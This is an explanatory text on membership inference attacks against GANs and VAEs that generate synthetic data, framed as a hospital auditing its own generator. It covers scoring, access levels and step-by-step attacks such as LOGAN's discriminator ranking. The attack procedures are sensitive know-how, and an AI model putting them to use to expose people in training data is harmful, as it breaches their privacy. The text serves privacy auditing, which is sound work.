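# Membership inference attacks that use the generative model behind synthetic data

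## What membership inference against a data generator is, and how its success is scored

Synthetic data are artificial records that an organisation draws from a model trained on real records and publishes in their place. Hospitals, banks and statistical offices hold legally protected data that outside researchers want. Synthetic data let these organisations share the statistical patterns without releasing the individual records. Whether those records stay private depends on how much the model has retained about each person.

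A membership inference attack takes one real record and guesses whether the model's training set contained it. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. Researchers first ran such attacks against classifiers, which assign a label to a record. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first ones against generative models, which produce new records resembling their training data.

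Suppose a hospital trains a generator, the model that produces synthetic records, on the records of 2,000 cancer patients from its archive. The hospital is deciding whether to publish 10,000 synthetic records. The 2,000 patients are called the members.

### What membership reveals

Suppose an insurer has a woman's age, her postcode and the blood values from a routine check-up, none of which mentions cancer. If the insurer can establish that her record was one of the 2,000, it learns her diagnosis, because the hospital trained only on cancer patients. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about health studies that compare sick people with a healthy control group, where knowing which group a person belonged to can be enough to know the illness. Hayes and colleagues add the example of a face generator trained on photographs of criminals.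 They also describe membership inference as a gateway to further attacks on the same model, since an attacker who knows that the data set covers a particular person has reason to try them.

Data protection authorities consider membership inference when judging whether a release is anonymous. In *Synthetic data*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that this depends on whether somebody could infer the original personal information from the synthetic records, and it lists membership inference as a known weakness of some generation methods. EDPB (2025), a set of slides by the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, says that an authority can examine resistance to membership inference when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) connects the attack to "linkability", one of the three risks that anonymisation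 must keep low under the EU's data protection regulation, and treats a successful attack as evidence that the risk remains.

A regulator may also want to run the attack against an organisation it suspects of training on data the organisation had no right to use. Hayes and colleagues have in mind cases like that of DeepMind, Google's AI company, which used patient records from the UK's National Health Service for purposes beyond direct care. In *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) designed a variant for regulators called set membership inference, in which the regulator decides which of two groups of records came from the training set.

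The test is weaker than it looks, though, as evidence against another developer. The accuser has to show that the attack seldom flags records the developer did not train on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can show this for a large production model, because the accuser does not know the training set and cannot afford to retrain the model without the disputed record. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that attacks that correctly flag a member often also flag non-members that closely resemble it, so the accused can reply that the attack detected a type of patient rather than a particular one.

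Zhang and colleagues accept the test when the data owner has prepared for it by picking one record at random from, say, 1,000 equally plausible ones and planting it in the data. If the developer never trained on the planted record, the probability that it ranks first among the 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. A hospital auditing its own generator doesn't need to plant a record, because it knows exactly which 2,000 records went into training and can count the attack's mistakes.

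### How a generator learns, and what it retains

Most of the early attacks target two kinds of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that the developer trains against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers, into a record. The discriminator takes a record and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the record is real. Training alternates between the two. In one step the developer feeds the discriminator a batch of real patients and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts its parameters so that the real ones score closer to 1 and the generated ones closer to 0. In the next step the developer adjusts the generator's parameters in whatever direction raises the scores of its output. With x for a real record, z for a latent code, G for the generator, D for the discriminator and E for an average,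 the objective is

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The generator never receives a real record as input and learns about the 2,000 patients only through the discriminator. Developers normally discard the discriminator after training because it has no further use, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *GAN-Leaks*.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they are trained towards the same objective. The encoder compresses a record into the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over latent codes, and the decoder rebuilds the record from a code drawn from that distribution. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the record and its rebuilt version, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. The divergence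 term keeps the codes in a known region. After training, the hospital can draw a code from the standard Gaussian and pass it through the decoder, which is the VAE's generator, to obtain a new artificial patient.

GANs and VAEs can both overfit, and attackers look for the differences this creates between training records and other records. Yeom and colleagues measure overfitting as the gap between a model's average loss (its error) on fresh records from the population and its average loss on the training records. If a developer trains a GAN for hundreds of passes over the same 2,000 patients, the discriminator may score those patients higher than real patients outside the training set, and the generator's output may cluster around them. An overfitted VAE reconstructs the records of its training patients more precisely than those of other patients.

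Generative models rarely overfit evenly across a data set. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, cite two cases from tables of personal data. TVAE, a VAE built for tables, overfitted to the rare class in a medical data set. TabDDPM, a diffusion model (one that generates records by removing noise step by step), heavily replicated records from certain demographic groups in the widely used Adult data set. In the hospital, the most exposed person is therefore likely to be someone like a 24-year-old with a tumour that appears only twice in the archive. The ICO advises publishers to protect such outliers by suppressing them or using differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the output distribution only slightly.

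A model that generalises well on average can still leak which records it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, by constructing a training procedure whose models generalise almost as well as normally trained ones and yet reveal membership exactly. The example is contrived, and a hospital that wrote its own training code need not worry about it, but it shows that a small gap between training and test loss is not enough reason to skip running the attack.

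An attacker can get a membership signal directly from a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a record. The classifier returns a probability for each possible diagnosis, and it tends to give the correct one a higher probability when the record was in its training set. A generator returns synthetic patients, so the attacker cannot submit the woman's record and get a number back. The attacker has to construct a score from something else, such as the discriminator, if it has leaked, or the distance between her record and the synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues mention another obstacle, which is that GANs under-represent some of their training data, and a patient whose kind the generator never produces may have little effect on the output.

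### The membership game

Researchers test an attack with a game whose answer is known. Yeom and colleagues gave an early version, and Ward and colleagues restate it for synthetic data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar version for classifiers. The game runs as follows, with the hospital as referee.

1. The hospital draws 2,000 records at random from its patient population, trains the generator on them and produces the synthetic records.
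2. It flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a record at random from the 2,000. On tails it draws a fresh record from the same population.
3. It hands the record to the attacker, along with whatever else the scenario allows: the synthetic records, perhaps other real records from the same population, perhaps the model itself.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

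Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the record alone gives no hint about how the coin fell. An attacker who wins more than half the time in the long run must have got information from the generator or its output. Yeom and colleagues draw the "tails" record from the whole population, members included, so that an attacker gains nothing from knowing which people were likelier to end up in the training set. In practice this makes very little difference, and most audits use records that the developer kept out of training.

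### Scoring the attacker

Nearly every attack gives each record a score, higher for likelier members, and labels the record a member if its score passes a threshold. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of members correctly labeled as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

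On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. Yeom and colleagues prefer the "membership advantage", which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and is 0 for random guessing. It equals twice the accuracy minus one, so each can be calculated from the other.

All of these figures average over people, and Carlini and colleagues object to averaging. They compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. At the hospital, attack A would expose two of the 2,000 patients with certainty, while attack B would be useless against any of them.

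The problem appears with real attacks too. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept 25,000 others as non-members, and ran a simple attack that labels a picture a member if the classifier's loss on it is low. The attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60%, but only 48% of the 1% of pictures it ranked most likely to be members were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members at the other end of the ranking.

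False positives matter a lot because most of the people an attacker might check are not in the data, which is why *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) criticised early work for leaving out the false positive rate. Suppose the insurer tests 100,000 people in the region, including all 2,000 patients. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% names 1,200 patients and 39,200 other people. About 3% of the people it names are patients, compared with 2% of the whole list, so the insurer has learned very little. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds only 100 patients, but it names only 98 other people, so about half the names are right. Yet the first attack scores higher on a balanced test, at 60% against 52%.

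An auditor should therefore report the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. *Finding Connections* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic data spread over several linked tables, uses the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0, 0.1% and 1% as its main measure and also reports the AUC for comparison with older work. Measuring such low rates requires many non-members. With 2,000 held-out patients, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that two are wrongly identified as members, so one chance error more or less changes the result considerably. Each run of Hilprecht and colleagues' experiments used 100 non-members, so a single run cannot measure a false positive rate between 0 and 1%.

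### Choosing the non-members

The game is fair only if the non-members come from the same population as the members. Otherwise an attack can score well by telling two populations apart. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) lists the usual ways test sets break this rule, and each can also happen with hospital data. An attack can recognize non-members by a new drug or coding scheme if they are next year's patients, or by differences in record-keeping if they come from another hospital. Matching the two groups on average is not enough, because their outliers may still differ.

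In *Synthetic and (Un)Secure*, Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues attack the image generator Stable Diffusion. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to distinguish real pictures in the generator's training collection from real pictures in a different collection, then tested it on further pictures from the same two sources. It reached an AUC of 0.972, with a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 0.2%. They present this as an attack with partial knowledge of the training data, but the classifier used nothing from Stable Diffusion, so the score can only reflect differences between the two collections.

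The medical test in *LOGAN* has a milder form of the same fault. Hayes and colleagues trained a generator on retina images with moderate to severe diabetic eye disease, while the non-members, which were the remaining images in the pool, showed little or none. An attack could therefore score better by recognising diseased eyes.

The remedy is to split the data randomly before training. Ward and colleagues draw three equal, non-overlapping sets from each data set: one for training, one as held-out non-members, and one as reference data, which are real records that the attacker may use for comparison. A hospital copying this design needs 6,000 records to audit a generator trained on 2,000. If some patients have several records, the hospital should split by patient, or the non-members will include people whose other records were used to train the generator.

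Two checks can then confirm that the split is fair. *FiMMIA* (2025) proposes training a simple classifier, with no access to the model under test, to separate members from non-members. On a fair split, the classifier's AUC stays around 0.5. Most of the recent text and image test sets that the paper checks this way fail. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a second check, which runs the same attack on the same records against another model trained on entirely different records. The attack's accuracy on this other model comes from the data, so only the additional accuracy on the real target counts as leakage.

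### Converting the early papers' accuracy figures

The early papers on generators report "accuracy" but define it in different ways. Hayes and colleagues use a pool of records in which 10% are members. The attacker knows how many members there are and picks that many records. Accuracy is the share of those picks that are correct, so random guessing scores 10% on average.

If an attacker names 100 faces from a pool of 1,000 that contains 100 members, an accuracy of 40% means that 40 of the named faces are members. Hayes and colleagues report this accuracy for an attacker who can only draw samples from a face generator. The true positive rate is 40/100, or 40%. The other 60 named faces are among the 900 non-members, so the false positive rate is 60/900, or 6.7%. In general, if members make up a share p of the pool and the attacker names as many records as there are members, an accuracy of a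 means a true positive rate of a and a false positive rate of (1 − a) × p/(1 − p).

Hilprecht and colleagues use balanced pools of M members and M non-members, and the attacker names M records as members. Since p is one half, an accuracy of a means a true positive rate of a and a false positive rate of 1 − a. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Reported accuracy | Members in pool | Score by guessing | True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage |
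|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, faces: 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 6.7% | 33 points |
| Hayes and colleagues, retina images: 22% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 19.5% | 2.5 points |
| Hilprecht and colleagues, handwritten digits: 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The 40% is thus a better result than it looks beside the 60%, though the advantage column overstates the gap because the two attacks use different thresholds. A fairer comparison runs the face attack on a balanced pool of 100 members and 100 non-members and has it flag 100 of them as members. At its old threshold it flags 40 members and about 7 non-members, which leaves another 53 flags. If these were spread at random over the remaining 60 members and 93 non-members, they would catch about 21 more members, bringing the total to 61%. The total would be higher if the rest of the attack's ranking is better than random.

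So the two figures describe attacks of roughly similar average strength, one against a GAN trained on faces and the other against a VAE trained on digits, but they aren't equally informative about confident identification. A false positive rate of 6.7% is closer to what an auditor needs than 40% is, but at that rate the insurer would still wrongly name more than 6,500 of the 98,000 people on its list who were never in the data.

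## Listing what an attacker would hold under each form of release

The referee in the membership game decides what the attacker receives along with the record, but in practice the publisher does, so the hospital's first step is to list everything it would release. That could be the whole trained model, the generator's weights, an interface that accepts latent codes, an interface that only returns samples, or one fixed file of 10,000 synthetic patients.

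Chen and colleagues classified the first four forms of release in their taxonomy of attacks on GANs, by whether the attacker can access the latent code, the generator and the discriminator. The fixed file needs its own level below those four, because its holder cannot request more records.

### The five levels of access

Full-model access means that the attacker holds every trained part, including a GAN's discriminator or a VAE's encoder. Chen and colleagues see only one way for this to happen on purpose: the developer publishes the entire GAN with its source code so that others can fine-tune it (continue its training on their own data). Hayes and colleagues add less deliberate routes, such as a data breach or a company shipping a compressed version of its cloud-trained model on mobile phones. Chen and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, but the hospital should still check for it, because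 a GAN checkpoint saved for resuming training contains both the generator and the discriminator, and a staff member could upload that file instead of the generator alone.

Under weight access, the attacker has the generator's parameters but not the discriminator. For a VAE, the attacker has the decoder but not the encoder. Attackers get this access when researchers publish a trained generator so that others can draw samples and verify results. Researchers working on differential privacy also usually assume this form of release, in which a developer shares the generator instead of the raw data.

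An attacker has input access when the developer keeps the model on a server but lets users choose or see the latent codes. Chen and colleagues give image processing and face editing as examples, since changing the code changes the features of the picture. The hospital would grant input access if it offered a web tool with sliders that change the latent code to make a synthetic patient older or sicker. A tool that accepts a request for "women over 60" and draws the latent code itself gives only query access.

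Query access, which a sampling service provides, lets the attacker draw as many fresh samples as they want, but not see or choose the codes. Charging a fee may not deter attackers. Hayes and colleagues estimated that their sample-based attack, which used 1.6 million samples, would cost about $2,400 at the prices Google then charged for queries to its image classifiers.

An attacker has file-only access when the hospital publishes 10,000 synthetic records and nothing else. If the hospital publishes a new file of that size from the same generator every year, the attacker holds 50,000 records after five years. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* that attacks improve as the number of synthetic records grows.

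Each level of access includes the ones below it. Someone with the weights can also choose latent codes, draw samples and save them to a file, so a hospital that shares weights should run the sample-based tests as well. The attack with the most access does not always score best. Against a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the Monte Carlo attack of Hilprecht and colleagues, which uses only samples, beat the LOGAN attack, which uses the discriminator.

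An interface that accepts a real record and returns something computed from it doesn't fit on this ladder. The hospital might reuse the discriminator as a data-quality tool that rates how plausible a record looks, or use the VAE to clean up records by encoding and rebuilding them. Either tool would give an attacker the output that a full-model attack relies on, without any release of the weights. *LOGAN*'s discriminator attack is often described as needing more than the discriminator's output. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025), for example, lists access to the discriminator's internals as a requirement, but the procedure it describes uses only the output scores.

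### What each attack requires

The early attacks differ in how they turn a model or its samples into a score:

- LOGAN reads the discriminator's score for the record. Without the discriminator, the attacker trains a new GAN on samples from the target and reads the new discriminator's score.
- The Monte Carlo attack counts the samples that fall close to the record.
- The reconstruction attack passes the record through a VAE and measures the error.
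- GAN-Leaks looks for the generator's closest output to the record, either among samples, by adjusting latent codes through an interface, or by using the weights.
- The co-membership attack, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, trains a small network to find latent codes that reproduce several records at once.

The sample counts below come from the original experiments.

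| Attack | Part of the model needed | Synthetic samples | Reference data | Known members | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN with the discriminator (GANs only) | Discriminator | None | No | No | Not needed |
| LOGAN without the discriminator | None | 1.6 million | No | No | Not needed, but a match can help |
| LOGAN without the discriminator, with side information | None | 480,000 | Known non-members, in some variants | 20–30% of the training set, in most variants | Not needed |
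| Monte Carlo | None | 1 million | Only to build the distance measure | No | Not needed |
| Reconstruction (VAEs only) | Encoder and decoder | None, but at least several hundred reconstructions per record | No | No | Comes with the model |
| GAN-Leaks, searching samples | None | About as many as there are training records | Only for calibration | No | Not needed |
| GAN-Leaks, searching latent codes | Interface that accepts latent codes | Repeated calls for each record | Only for calibration | No | Not needed |
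| GAN-Leaks with weights | Generator's weights | None | Only for calibration | No | Comes with the weights |
| Co-membership | Generator's weights | None | No | No, but the records must share one status | Comes with the weights |

All the LOGAN attacks assume that the attacker knows the size of the training set, which the hospital would probably state in its documentation. An attacker who doesn't know the size can set a threshold on the score instead, since the true members tend to rank highest.

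Known members are much harder to obtain. At the hospital, knowing 20–30% of the training set means having identified 400 to 600 patients. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attacker might find such records in leaked data sets or on social networks. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude attacks that use known members because, they argue, an attacker who has part of the training set has already breached privacy. An auditor inside the hospital can run these attacks easily, but should report the result as a worst case.

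Hilprecht and colleagues list only samples as a requirement for the Monte Carlo attack, but their best-performing distance measure also relied on real data. It first compresses each image with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, and they fitted this method to 10,000 real images that were neither members nor test records. An attacker without real data could try fitting it to the synthetic records, although Hilprecht and colleagues did not test this.

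GAN-Leaks works without reference data, but having them improves its score. To calibrate the score, the attacker must train a second generator on related data that do not overlap with the training set, then subtract that generator's error on the same record. This keeps a record from looking like a non-member just because any generator would reproduce it poorly. The related data need not closely match the training set. When Chen and colleagues attacked generators trained on one collection of celebrity faces without using the generators' weights, they calibrated with a generator trained on a different face collection. An attacker might similarly use another hospital's cancer records.

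The co-membership attack requires that either all or none of the records in a bundle were in the training set. This assumption suits medical data, where one patient often has several scans. Liu and colleagues trained a GAN on the chest X-rays of 100 patients, with 10 scans each. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.85 from a single scan and 0.96 from eight scans of the same patient. Set membership inference also tests groups of records, but it pools ordinary record scores, so an auditor can use it at any level of access.

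Liu and colleagues point out that the co-membership attack could also work without the generator's weights, by calling the generator repeatedly to estimate how each change to the attacking network affects the result. They did not test this version. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit image, their attacking network has more than 88,000 adjustable parameters. The estimate takes at least one generator call per parameter at each of 1,000 steps, or roughly 90 million calls for one image. The table therefore lists weights as the requirement.

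### Attacks that run on a published file

Four of the nine rows in the table describe attacks that work from synthetic records, so a hospital that publishes only a file is still exposed to them. These are LOGAN without the discriminator (with or without side information), Monte Carlo, and the sample-searching form of GAN-Leaks. The calculation is the same whether the records come from a live service or a download. Van Breugel and colleagues write that the earlier attacks all require access to the generative model, adding in a footnote "though with varying extents". Without the footnote, the sentence wrongly suggests that such a hospital is safe from all of them.

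The rest of the paper supports this reading. In their table of attacks, van Breugel and colleagues mark the sample-based version of LOGAN, and a variant that uses known non-members, as needing no generation access. They mark Monte Carlo and GAN-Leaks as needing it by default, but explain that an attacker can draw from the published records instead. They ran all of these attacks without generation access as comparisons for their own attack, DOMIAS, which compares the density of synthetic records around the target with the density of real reference records there.

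The marks in that table also don't fit the number of samples the attacks originally used. Van Breugel and colleagues describe Monte Carlo and GAN-Leaks as assuming unlimited generation. Hilprecht and colleagues did use a million samples for Monte Carlo, but Chen and colleagues deliberately limited GAN-Leaks to a number of the same order as the training set. For the hospital, that is about 2,000 samples, fewer than the 10,000 in the planned file. LOGAN, which supposedly needs no generation access, used 1.6 million. It can still run on the file, because the attacker's GAN can train on the same 10,000 records repeatedly, but it would learn from much less varied data.

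Attacks weaken when the attacker has few samples. Chen and colleagues found that a larger sample generally contains a closer match to the target record, and Hilprecht and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising at a million samples for one of their tighter definitions of "close". Ward and colleagues ran the attacks against nine generators for tables, using only a synthetic file as large as the training set (250 to 4,000 records). LOGAN's average AUC never exceeded 0.505. Against the most vulnerable generator, a Bayesian network, Monte Carlo reached 0.625 and the GAN-Leaks distance 0.665. Ward and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with unlimited samples, so it is unclear how much of the weakness is due to the size of the file and how much to the attacks themselves.

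### What "black-box" and "no-box" mean

A hospital that looks up published scores for its form of release will find "black-box" used for quite different situations. The term came from attacks on classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query the model and knows the distribution of the training data. Hayes and colleagues and Chen and colleagues applied the idea to generators, where a query means drawing a sample. Van Breugel and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has only the published file.

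*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for auditing synthetic data with attacks, gives "black-box" another meaning. Its black-box attacker knows the generator exactly and can apply it to any data set. "Generator" here means the whole procedure that turns a real data set into a synthetic one, including training. The attacker can therefore rerun the hospital's method on other patients' records, but has no query access to the model trained on the 2,000 and so cannot draw extra samples from it.

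Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) follow this definition in *What do you want from theory alone?*, their audit of differentially private generators, and also assume the attacker knows every training record except the one being tested.

| Source | Term | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Black-box | Query access |
| Chen and colleagues | Full black-box | Query access |
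| Chen and colleagues | Partial black-box | Input access |
| Van Breugel and colleagues | Black-box | File-only access, plus reference data for their own attack |
| Houssiau and colleagues | Black-box | File-only access, plus the publisher's method |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Black-box | File-only access, plus the publisher's method and all the other training records |
| Houssiau and colleagues | No-box | File-only access, with no information about the method |
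| Ward and colleagues | No-box | File-only access, plus reference data, with no information about the method |

Papers also use "white-box" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use it for access to the generator's weights. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the GAN-Leaks attack, which uses the generator's internals, but shortly afterward calls LOGAN the only white-box work on GANs. That is consistent only if "white-box" means having the discriminator. Annamalai and colleagues also test an "active white-box" attacker, who tampers with the training. No form of release lets an outsider do that, but an auditor inside the hospital can.

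Misreading the label "black-box" can lead to a wrong decision. Annamalai and colleagues audited MST, a differentially private generator for tables, at an epsilon of 4.0 (epsilon sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and lower is stronger). They measured a leakage of 0.00 with black-box attacks and 3.10 with white-box attacks. A hospital that took "black-box" to mean query access might conclude that a sampling service built on MST leaks nothing, but the attackers in that test had no sampling service to query.

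When a paper's label is unclear, the experiment usually shows what it means. If the attacker draws a million samples, or asks for new ones during the attack, the paper assumes query access. If the attacker works from a set about as large as a publisher would release, the paper probably assumes file-only access. Training further models with the publisher's own method suggests that the paper assumes the method is known, which is separate from access to the trained model.

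The hospital's list therefore needs an entry for documentation. If the hospital publishes the file with a paper that names the software and settings, an attacker can use the same method to train shadow models on data whose membership the attacker knows. Houssiau and colleagues treat a known method as the normal case, in keeping with good security practice. Ward and colleagues object that a publisher can defeat such attacks by not disclosing the method, and they recommend revealing as little as possible.

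Secrecy about the generator may hinder an outsider, but an auditor who relies on it will underestimate the risk if a former employee reveals the details. The TAPAS toolbox covers a middle case, "uncertain-box", in which the attacker knows the method but not its settings. An attacker would be in this position if a hospital's documentation mentioned a GAN but left out the number of training passes.

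## Testing with the discriminator: the LOGAN attacks

The LOGAN attacks of Hayes and colleagues use a discriminator to score a record's membership. An attacker with full access to the target model uses that model's discriminator, while one who has only samples from it must train a substitute.

### Ranking records by the discriminator's score

The full-model attack has four steps, given here as the hospital would run them on its own GAN.

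1. Collect the candidates: the 2,000 training patients and 2,000 patients from the same archive whom the hospital kept out of training.
2. Pass each candidate's record through the saved discriminator and note the output.
3. Sort the candidates from the highest output to the lowest.
4. Name the top n as members, where n is the size of the training set (here 2,000).

The attacker doesn't train a model, so the test needs only one pass per record through the hospital's existing discriminator. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it also works on discriminators that output an unbounded number instead of a probability.

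Suppose the pool contains only six patients, three of them members.

| Patient | In the training set | Discriminator's score | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.97 | Member |
| B | Yes | 0.91 | Member |
| C | No | 0.64 | Member (wrong) |
| D | Yes | 0.58 | Non-member (wrong) |
| E | No | 0.41 | Non-member |
| F | No | 0.22 | Non-member |

Two of the three named patients are members, so the accuracy as Hayes and colleagues define it is 67%, against 50% for guessing. The attacker names exactly as many patients as there are members, so each non-member named means a member is missed. Here the attacker names C and misses D. The member scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member, which gives an AUC of 0.89. An attacker who named only patients scoring above 0.9 would find A and B without naming any non-members.

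### Why a discriminator retains its training records

The GAN objective rewards the discriminator for giving real records high scores, and the only real records in training are those of the 2,000 patients. Each pass over the data pushes their scores up again, while nothing in the objective directly raises the score of a patient who was left out. If the discriminator has learned what real patients have in common, the left-out patient also scores high. But a large network can also satisfy the objective by memorizing the 2,000 records individually, and then the left-out patient scores no better than a synthetic one.

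Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, watched this happen. They trained GANs on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs and recorded the discriminator's output throughout. At first the scores of real and generated faces overlapped. Later they drifted apart, and real faces from outside the training set began to score like generated ones. The fewer training images there were, the earlier image quality began to fall. Karras and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio:

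r = (average score of training records − average score of held-out records) / (average score of training records − average score of generated records)

An r of 0 means no overfitting, and an r of 1 means that the discriminator gives unseen real records the same average score as generated ones. In the six-patient example, the members average 0.82 and the non-members 0.42. If generated patients averaged 0.10, r would be about 0.55. Karras and colleagues use the raw outputs, before any conversion to a probability. The numerator alone is the usual definition of overfitting in a GAN, according to *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023).

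Discriminators can also overfit on larger data sets. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) reports that as a large GAN trained on all of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures of objects and animals, the gap between the discriminator's accuracy on training images and on unseen ones kept growing. Randomly distorting the images before they reach the discriminator reduces overfitting, but *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) reports that a discriminator trained this way on 1,000 faces still performed poorly on unseen ones.

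A discriminator that has memorised its training records does not necessarily make the generator copy them. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* points out that such a discriminator penalises every generated record except exact copies of training records, which would push the generator towards copying. Karras and colleagues describe a different outcome, in which the discriminator's feedback becomes meaningless and training diverges. The hospital could therefore have a discriminator that identifies all 2,000 patients and a generator that produces poor records without copying real ones, so it has to test the two separately.

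### What the discriminator revealed

Hayes and colleagues ran their attacks on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of faces from the web, on the CIFAR-10 image collection, and on a set of 88,702 retina scans. For LFW and CIFAR-10, they trained on a random 10% of the images. For the retina scans, they trained on the roughly 17,500 that showed moderate to severe diabetic eye disease.

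LOGAN tests its attacks on three kinds of model. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional networks, the usual type for images. DCGAN+VAE is a hybrid in which one network serves as both the GAN's generator and the VAE's decoder. BEGAN has an unusual discriminator, which compresses and rebuilds each image, then judges the image by the quality of the rebuilt version. The table gives the best accuracy for each collection.

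| Training data | Members | Guessing | With the discriminator | With samples only | With samples and some known records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,323 | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
| Retina scans | About 17,500 | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

The attack found every member in the first two collections when it used the discriminator. The retina result is harder to interpret because the non-members mostly had healthy eyes (see the first section).

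These scores depend on how long the model has trained. Against the hybrid model on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 10% and 20% for about 250 epochs (passes over the training data), then climbed to 80% by epoch 400. An audit at epoch 200 would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of releasing the version from epoch 400. Hayes and colleagues also trained on the ten people with the most photographs in LFW, whose photos make up 12.2% of the dataset. On this subset, the attack reached 80% after 100 epochs, and 98% against DCGAN after 400.

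BEGAN leaked far less. After 400 epochs, the attack reached 19% on CIFAR-10, 62% on the random face set and 60% on the ten most photographed people. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that a model that generalises well protects its training data. The CIFAR-10 result supports them, but the 62% on random faces is mild only compared with 100%. It comes with a false positive rate of only about 4%, which a hospital should count as a serious leak. They then dropped BEGAN from the sample-based tests because it did not seem vulnerable, so they have no figures for how much its samples reveal.

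### Training a substitute discriminator on samples

An attacker with query access has no discriminator to read, so the sample-based attack builds one.

1. Draw samples from the target generator.
2. Train a new GAN on them, treating the target's samples as the real data and the new generator's output as the fake data.
3. Pass the candidates through the new discriminator, sort the scores and name the top n.

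If the target's output clusters around the patient records it trained on, the new discriminator learns to give high scores in those regions, so members should rank higher. The attacker needs only the target's output, so the attack applies to any generator, including a VAE's decoder.

Hayes and colleagues got their best results after 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, or about 1.6 million fresh samples in total. The training took about 42 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker who had only the hospital's planned file would have to use each record 160 times, and the attacker's own discriminator might then memorise the synthetic records instead of learning where they cluster.

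Hayes and colleagues always used a DCGAN for the attack. On faces, the attack scored 40% against a DCGAN and 38% against the hybrid, so matching the architecture made almost no difference. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the scores were 37% and 20%. The ten most photographed people were again easier to attack, with a score of 63% against both models.

Hayes and colleagues split the records that the attacker named as training members into fifths by score, and the top fifth had the highest accuracy in every setting.

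In the LOGAN experiments, the attack's lead over guessing shrank as the training set grew, and it was negligible when 90% of the pool was in training. The LOGAN paper suggests that a few training records may be inherently hard to identify and reduce the attack's accuracy more when most of the pool is in training. The scoring method also limits the lead. When 90% of the pool are members, guessing scores 90%, so even a perfect attack can lead by only 10 points. An auditor should keep the share of members fixed when comparing training sets of different sizes.

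Two simpler ideas failed. In the first, Hayes and colleagues measured each candidate's average distance to many generated images and labeled the closest candidates as members, which did no better than random guessing. This average mostly reflects how typical an image is, and a single generated image very close to a training image hardly changes it. In the second, they trained a shadow model on 10% of the training set and mixed its output into the attacker's training data. This attack scored only about 18% on faces, less than half the score of the attack without the shadow model's output.

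### Attackers who know some of the records

Hayes and colleagues then tested attackers who already know whether some records were in the training data. In one group of variants, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier, with the target's samples and any known members labelled as real and the known non-members labelled as fake. In the other, the attacker trains a GAN as before, adding known members to the real data and known non-members to the fake data. The attacker adds these records only after the first 1,000 steps because adding them earlier produced a weaker discriminator.

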